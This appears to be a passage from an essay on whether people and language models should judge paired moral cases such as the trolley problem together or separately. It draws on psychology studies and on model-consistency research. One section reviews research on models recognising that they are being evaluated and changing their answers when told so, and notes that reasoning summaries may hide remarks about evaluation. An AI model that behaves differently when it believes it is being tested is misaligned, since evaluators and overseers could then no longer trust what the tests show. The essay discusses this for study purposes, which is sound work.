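Psychologists have long worried that people who see both versions of a problem will work out what the experimenter hopes to find. Lambdin and Shaffer (2009), in *Are within-subjects designs transparent?*, gave 72 students both versions of three well-known problems and asked them to guess the hypothesis. Even with lenient scoring, only 32 percent guessed correctly for a disease problem like the one described earlier, 7 percent for a child custody case and 3 percent for a choice of lotteries. The students understood the task, since 88 percent guessed correctly for a deliberately obvious example. Putting the two versions on the same page made no significant difference.

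Lambdin and Shaffer also asked 46 members of a society for research on judgment and decision making how transparent the problems would be. More than half expected the custody case to be completely transparent. So researchers can greatly overestimate how easily people see through an experiment. Lambdin and Shaffer recommend asking participants to guess the hypothesis afterwards.

People also seem to feel less pressure to be consistent than researchers feared. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) compared designs in six studies and found that asking the same people more than once tended to give the same results as asking them once. But Liu and Zhang point to later, much larger experiments in which repeated questions produced somewhat weaker effects.

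A language model is probably more likely than a student to recognise what the experimenter is doing, because it was very probably trained on texts that discuss these experiments. But it could recognise the trolley problem without recognising a consistency test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) separates two beliefs that a model may express in its reasoning: that a question comes from something like an exam or benchmark, and that the user is testing the model. Explaining agreement this way would require a more specific belief, that the experimenter will compare the model's two verdicts.

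It would also have to act on that belief. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews one study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned a test, and another in which the ability to recognise a test varied independently of the tendency to act on it. Yet telling a model about a test can change its answers. *Value Leakage* (2026) measures how far models' own values bias their answers. Adding a note to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias, and almost every model given the note showed some reduction.

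The researcher could add a note to one version of the paired cases saying that the experiment tests consistency, and a note to another saying that the two verdicts need not match. If the model already matches its verdicts because it has recognised the test, the note about consistency should raise agreement little, while the other note should reduce it. If the note about consistency raises agreement sharply, the model probably wasn't already acting on a belief that its consistency was being tested.

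Notes about an experiment can also change answers by making the question clearer, as Gui and Toubia's main experiment illustrates. They asked GPT-4o mini whether a customer would buy each of 40 products at 11 prices, from zero to twice the normal price, with one product and one price in each prompt. About 1,000 Americans who answered similar questions became less willing to buy as the price rose, but the simulated customers were most willing at intermediate prices.

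Gui and Toubia attribute this result to details the prompt left open. When they raised the price, the model also assumed that competing products cost more and that the customer had paid more last time. The model has to invent a simulated customer's past, so the price in the question can affect that past, which can't happen with a real customer. The prompt was *blinded*, meaning it didn't mention the experiment, so the model could treat a high price as a clue about the shop.

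Gui and Toubia used an *unblinded* prompt, which explained that the experimenters had chosen the price at random and gave the range. Prediction errors fell in every model they tested, by between 1 percent and more than 60 percent. However, the unblinded prompt also asked the model to act as an expert predicting customers' behaviour rather than as a customer, so some of the improvement may have come from the change of role.

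A model that reads Push alone may also fill in missing details, for example by assuming that one body might not stop a trolley. After reading Switch, it may infer that the experimenter means both rescues to be certain. It may then permit pushing more often because its interpretation of the story has changed, not to make its answers look consistent. The researcher can test this by presenting Push alone with a statement that the plan is sure to work. If this raises the rate as much as adding Switch does, a clearer story may explain the shift. But the statement could also give the detail too much weight, as the competitor's price did with the Coke.

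### Why the model's explanation can't settle the matter

Asking the model why its verdicts agree is worthwhile, and much easier than running all these conditions, but several different causes could lead to the same explanation. A model that permits pushing only because it has just permitted flipping the switch may still write that five lives outweigh one, since people often defend that verdict in those words.

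Inserted verdicts provide a partial check on the model's explanation. Suppose the model appeals to the number of lives after an inserted permission, and to a rule against killing after an inserted prohibition. Its stated principle then depends on a word the researcher chose, so the model wasn't applying either principle consistently. Its explanation could still describe part of what happened, because the inserted word may have led it to adopt the principle, which may then have led to its verdict on Push.

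A model's report about an earlier answer can also differ from how it uses that answer. In 32 to 40 percent of the trials by Wang and colleagues, depending on how they inserted the text, Claude Opus 4.5 either recognised the insertion and followed it anyway, or resisted it without recognising it. A model's not mentioning a test is also weak evidence that it didn't notice the test, because some companies show only a summary of a model's reasoning. *Value Leakage* warns that such summaries may leave out remarks about evaluation.

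People can also be wrong about an experiment without realising it. One of Lambdin and Shaffer's students was very confident and called the disease problem completely transparent, but thought it was about how many people would die under each programme.

A stated reason is more useful if the researcher treats it as a prediction. If the model permits pushing because five lives outweigh one, it should become less willing to push when pushing saves only two people. Its verdict on Push should also stay the same when the researcher reverses the inserted verdict on Switch. In the invented example, that reversal lowered the rate of permission from 0.75 to 0.20, although pushing saved five people either way.

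## Whether joint or separate verdicts show the underlying judgment

Knowing why two verdicts agree in a shared context doesn't settle whether those verdicts or the separate ones show what the judge thinks. The same problem arises with people. If a woman changes her verdict on Switch after seeing Push beside it, the comparison may have corrected her view or distorted it.

### Seeing the whole pattern

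Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2002) argue in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* that people who judge moral or legal cases in isolation produce a pattern of outcomes they would reject if they could see all of it. A major reason is that someone who sees a case alone compares it mainly with others of the same kind.

Sunstein's later paper *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018) includes an example described in a post of the same title on the blog Conversable Economist (2018). People considered giving to a programme that detects skin cancer in farm workers or to a fund that protects dolphin breeding grounds. Those who saw only one cause offered about the same amount for either, and expected more satisfaction from helping the dolphins. Those who saw both offered far more for the farm workers. This is presumably because dolphins rank high among animals in need of protection,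 skin cancer ranks lower among threats to human health, and people ask whether farm workers matter more than dolphins only when they compare the two causes.

This is a good argument for joint verdicts because it doesn't rely on a moral theory that the donors might reject. The donors apply their own standard and find that their separate answers fail it. Barak-Corren and colleagues add that comparison encourages people to deliberate and look for a principle they can state and would endorse. They cite a hiring experiment by Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman, in which employers who assessed candidates separately preferred men for mathematical tasks and women for verbal ones. Employers who compared candidates chose by performance.

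But we can tell that comparison improved the hiring decisions only because we already know that performance should determine who is hired. The candidates were also competing for a job, so the decision was already comparative. Judging Switch and Push doesn't require choosing between them, and philosophers disagree about which features of the two cases matter.

Deliberation may also favour principles that are easy to state over correct ones, as may have happened to double effect in the trolley experiments. Barak-Corren and colleagues advise managers to give employees who make routine moral judgments a principle that supports the outcome the manager wants. If that works, an employee's considered verdict may partly reflect which principle her manager gave her.

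### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers compare cases when they use reflective equilibrium, a method associated with John Rawls in which a person adjusts her principles and her verdicts on cases until they fit together. *Limitations of Computational Morality* says the method is widely used in moral philosophy and has the advantage of requiring no particular normative stance at the start.

A person might think that turning the switch is permissible but pushing is wrong. The principle "save the most lives" fits her first verdict but not her second, so she tries double effect, which fits both. She then considers a side track that loops back to the main one, so that the trolley would still reach the five if it didn't hit the man on the loop. His death is now the means of saving them, and double effect seems to forbid turning the switch. If she still thinks turning it is permissible, she has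 to change either her principle or that verdict. She may revise her principle or her verdicts again as she considers more cases.

Reflective equilibrium requires comparing cases, but an experiment with two cases covers only a small part of the process. A participant who notices a conflict between her verdicts can most easily remove it by changing one of them. Reflective equilibrium also allows her to keep both verdicts and look for a relevant difference between the cases.

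The method also needs some verdicts that don't already depend on the principle she is testing. If she condemned turning the switch only to match her verdict on pushing, she can't cite the match as support for a rule against killing. Separate verdicts are better evidence for this purpose if they are reasonably stable, but philosophers' separate verdicts often aren't.

### What comparison can distort

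Most moral decisions arise one at a time. A bystander at a real trolley switch, for example, would have no second case to compare. Separate verdicts are therefore probably the better guide to what people will think when they have to act.

Comparison can also draw attention to a difference that matters little in either case. In another of Sunstein's examples, described by Conversable Economist, people priced two CD players. One held 20 discs and had 0.01 percent distortion, while the other held five and had 0.003 percent. Among people who saw only one player, those shown the 20-disc player would pay more. People who saw both would pay more for the one with less distortion, having learned that lower distortion means better sound. But a buyer takes only one player home, where she may never hear the difference in distortion and will notice having to change discs more often.

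Something similar can happen with moral cases. Landy and colleagues found that people rated an indirect killing that saved five lives less favourably when they saw it beside a direct killing that saved 100. Whether an act is permissible may depend on what else the agent could have done, but the person in the first story could not have saved the 100 people in the second.

Defenders of joint verdicts can reply that separate judgment involves comparison too. If people spontaneously compare a single case with others of its kind, as Sunstein and colleagues believe, presenting a partner case only replaces or adds to the cases they recall. Nor are separate verdicts right just because decisions arrive one at a time. A judge who sentences one defendant at a time may treat similar defendants very differently, and nobody could discover this from a single hearing.

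How much this matters depends on how valuable coherence is. The legal scholar Mark Kelman questioned its value in a response that Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues discuss in *Is Incoherence Outrageous?* Suppose two cases are morally equivalent, and someone permits the act in one and condemns it in the other. If there is a right answer, she has given it exactly once. If she makes her verdicts match, she will be right twice or not at all. If she is as likely to abandon the right verdict as the wrong one, she will still be right once on average, so she becomes more consistent but no more accurate.

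Comparison therefore improves her accuracy only if it makes her more likely to abandon the mistaken verdict. Noticing the conflict is still useful, because she then knows that one of her verdicts is wrong.

### Judgments made when someone asks

Sunstein concludes that neither separate nor joint evaluation is reliable. People can neglect an important feature when they see one option, and give too much weight to an unimportant one when they see two. For example, suppose one candidate for Congress would create 5,000 jobs but has a misdemeanour conviction, and another would create 1,000 jobs and has no convictions. People rate the second higher when they consider the candidates separately, but prefer the first when they compare them. A voter might reasonably regret either answer, depending on how strong a sign of dishonesty the conviction is and how likely the promised jobs are.

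Sellers can exploit both joint and separate evaluation by choosing what buyers see. An experimenter also chooses the partner case, even if she doesn't intend to influence the verdict. A person might judge Switch one way beside Push and another way beside a case in which turning the switch saves nobody. Each partner case could therefore produce a different joint verdict on Switch, and someone who prefers joint verdicts has to explain which one shows the underlying judgment.

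Sunstein thinks whether joint or separate evaluation is better depends on the purpose, such as preventing discrimination or deterring wrongdoing. He also says that "global evaluation" would sometimes be much better than either, though it is often infeasible. In ethics, global evaluation would presumably mean judging a case against every relevant case and principle, which is close to the aim of reflective equilibrium.

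A more radical view is that people often have no judgment until someone asks for one. *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* (Collins, 2018) recounts an example from Sunstein in which Mary's health plan enrols her automatically at its cheapest level, and she prefers to stay there. If she had started with a different plan, she would have preferred that one. There may therefore be no fact about which plan she preferred before she was in either. Similarly, a person may form her verdict on Switch from whatever the question brings to mind, such as the number of lives or the memory of a man falling from a bridge. In that case, neither the separate nor the joint verdict reveals a judgment she already had.

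This is plausible for Switch, but less so for Push, which many people condemn in any order. Someone who condemns pushing in every arrangement had a stable attitude toward it before the experiment, even if that attitude is only a strong aversion.

A judgment can be worth trusting even if someone has only just formed it. A jury has no verdict when a trial begins, yet we trust a verdict reached after hearing both sides more than one reached by tossing a coin. If people form their verdicts on demand, we should ask whether judging the cases together or apart better helps them consider the right reasons, which the rate of agreement doesn't show.

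### Performance and competence in language models

We usually assume that a person has an underlying view, since she can remember her opinion, defend it and act on it later. It is less clear what would count as a language model having an underlying view.

Haas and colleagues address a related question in a 2026 *Nature* paper by distinguishing moral performance from moral competence. The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author, explains the distinction in UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site. A model performs well if it produces morally appropriate outputs, and it is competent if it does so on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

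The definition of "competence" in *Nature* favours neither joint nor separate verdicts, because a joint verdict can also rest on irrelevant considerations. A model that calls pushing permissible only because it has just written "yes" lacks competence, even if pushing is permissible. Linguists use "competence" differently, for a speaker's knowledge of her language, which slips of the tongue can obscure. In that sense, we might treat a model's separate verdicts as slips and its joint verdicts as evidence of its competence.

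Kilov, Hendy and colleagues define moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. A single verdict can accord with a principle by luck, but a person or model with the ability must also follow the principle in new cases. One pair of matching verdicts is therefore weak evidence of moral competence.

May's examples suggest a better test. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong but may be acceptable if you are planning a surprise party, while lying on a Monday rather than a Tuesday makes no difference. A competent model should change its verdict for the party but not for the day of the week. Switch and Push suit this test poorly because people disagree about whether the difference between them is relevant.

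The researchers also want scenarios that aren't in models' training data, which rules out most trolley problems. One of their scenarios involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. According to the *UAB Reporter* article, May doesn't think current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

### Three standards for attributing a judgment

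One standard is *stability*, which counts a model as judging that pushing is wrong if it gives that verdict in nearly all fresh conversations, however the researcher words the question. This standard works well for predicting what users will hear. It doesn't require the same verdict when the facts change. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models dilemmas about breaking moral rules, each in its own session. They then added details that stressed the benefit of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with people close to the agent. Most of these additions made the models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the action that broke the rule.

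Some of this may be good judgment. Many people think it is acceptable to do more for their own child than for a stranger. But a mention of terrified screams is a weaker reason to judge two cases differently if the victims suffer just as much in both. So a researcher must decide which differences are relevant before she can say whether a model's judgment is unstable.

It may also be wrong to demand stable verdicts from a model with many users. According to Wasson and colleagues, Haas and colleagues argue that such a model should accommodate several sets of moral commitments in parallel. A model that permits turning the switch in 80 percent of conversations might be following one set of commitments in those conversations and another in the rest.

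The ceiling on agreement from the first section can be used to check this. Suppose the model adopts one set of commitments at the start of each conversation and applies it to both cases, and how often it adopts each set doesn't depend on which case it sees. Its verdicts will be linked in a shared context, but it will permit each act as often as before, so agreement can't exceed the ceiling. If agreement does exceed the ceiling, something in the conversation must be changing the model's verdicts.

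Another standard is *application*, by which a model has the relevant judgment if it can apply a principle when shown the cases it needs to compare. We often judge people this way. If a student contradicts herself but sees the conflict when her teacher points it out, and then handles new examples correctly, she has understood something, even if she needed the prompt.

This standard may be too generous. A barrister can apply whichever principle suits her client, and a language model may likewise apply double effect in one conversation and utilitarianism in the next. Skill in applying principles doesn't commit either of them to a particular verdict on pushing.

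The most demanding standard is *reflection*, which treats a verdict as the underlying judgment if it survives reconsideration and a reversal of the order of the cases. This is close to what philosophers mean by a considered judgment. It is hard to test because a model that keeps its verdict when asked to think again may only be repeating an answer still in its context, and one that changes its verdict may only be deferring to the person asking. A researcher can present the cases in both orders, ask the model for the strongest argument against each verdict, and then check whether the final verdicts match.

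### One result under all three standards

A hypothetical model permits turning the switch in 95 percent of fresh conversations and pushing in 5 percent. When it judges Switch and then Push in the same conversation, it permits both acts 90 percent of the time.

By the stability standard, this model's underlying judgment is that pushing is wrong, and its answer after Switch that pushing is permissible doesn't express that judgment. Its separate verdicts are also consistent with the doctrine of double effect, so the shared context may have led it to abandon a good position.

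The model may meet the application standard if it permits pushing because five lives outweigh one and applies that principle correctly to other cases. Matching verdicts on one pair don't show this, since the model could just be repeating its answer.

The researcher hasn't tested the reflection standard, because she used only one order and didn't ask the model to reconsider. Suppose she puts Push first and the model condemns both acts 90 percent of the time. Its verdicts on the two cases still agree about as often as before, but whether it permits killing someone depends on the order of the cases. By the reflection standard, it would have no judgment about either act unless reconsideration made the verdicts from the two orders agree.

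The evidence on reversal isn't encouraging. Wasson and colleagues found that the models' rankings usually changed when the order of the two wrongs was reversed, but they leave open whether having the models reason first would help. Sauter and Schirmer found only marginal differences when they turned reasoning on, but they were testing the effect of added details and averaged over the order of the options.

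### Verdicts that nobody compares

Two nurses at different hospitals ask the same model whether to report a colleague who made a minor error and corrected it at once. If the model says yes in 80 percent of fresh conversations, the nurses have a 32 percent chance of getting opposite answers. Each sees only one answer, possibly with a persuasive explanation, and has no reason to suspect that the other nurse got a different one.

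Sunstein and colleagues studied a similar legal problem in punitive damages and administrative penalties, and their article considers institutional reforms to reduce incoherence in such decisions. Unlike a court, a developer can put the same case to the same judge a thousand times before anyone relies on the answer. That would show that the nurses' answers disagree, but not which answer is right.

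Long conversations carry the opposite risk. Suppose a manager asks a model about an employee who broke a rule, but forgets to mention that he had already received two warnings. The model recommends leniency. She then asks about four other employees in the same conversation. With its first answer still in context, the model may recommend leniency for them too. She may trust the advice more because it is consistent, even though all five recommendations could result from her one omission.

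If she opened a new conversation for each employee, the mistake wouldn't carry over from one case to the next, but she might treat similar employees differently. She would do better to describe all five cases fully in one message, then ask again in a new conversation with the order reversed. If a recommendation changes, she should decide that employee's case herself.
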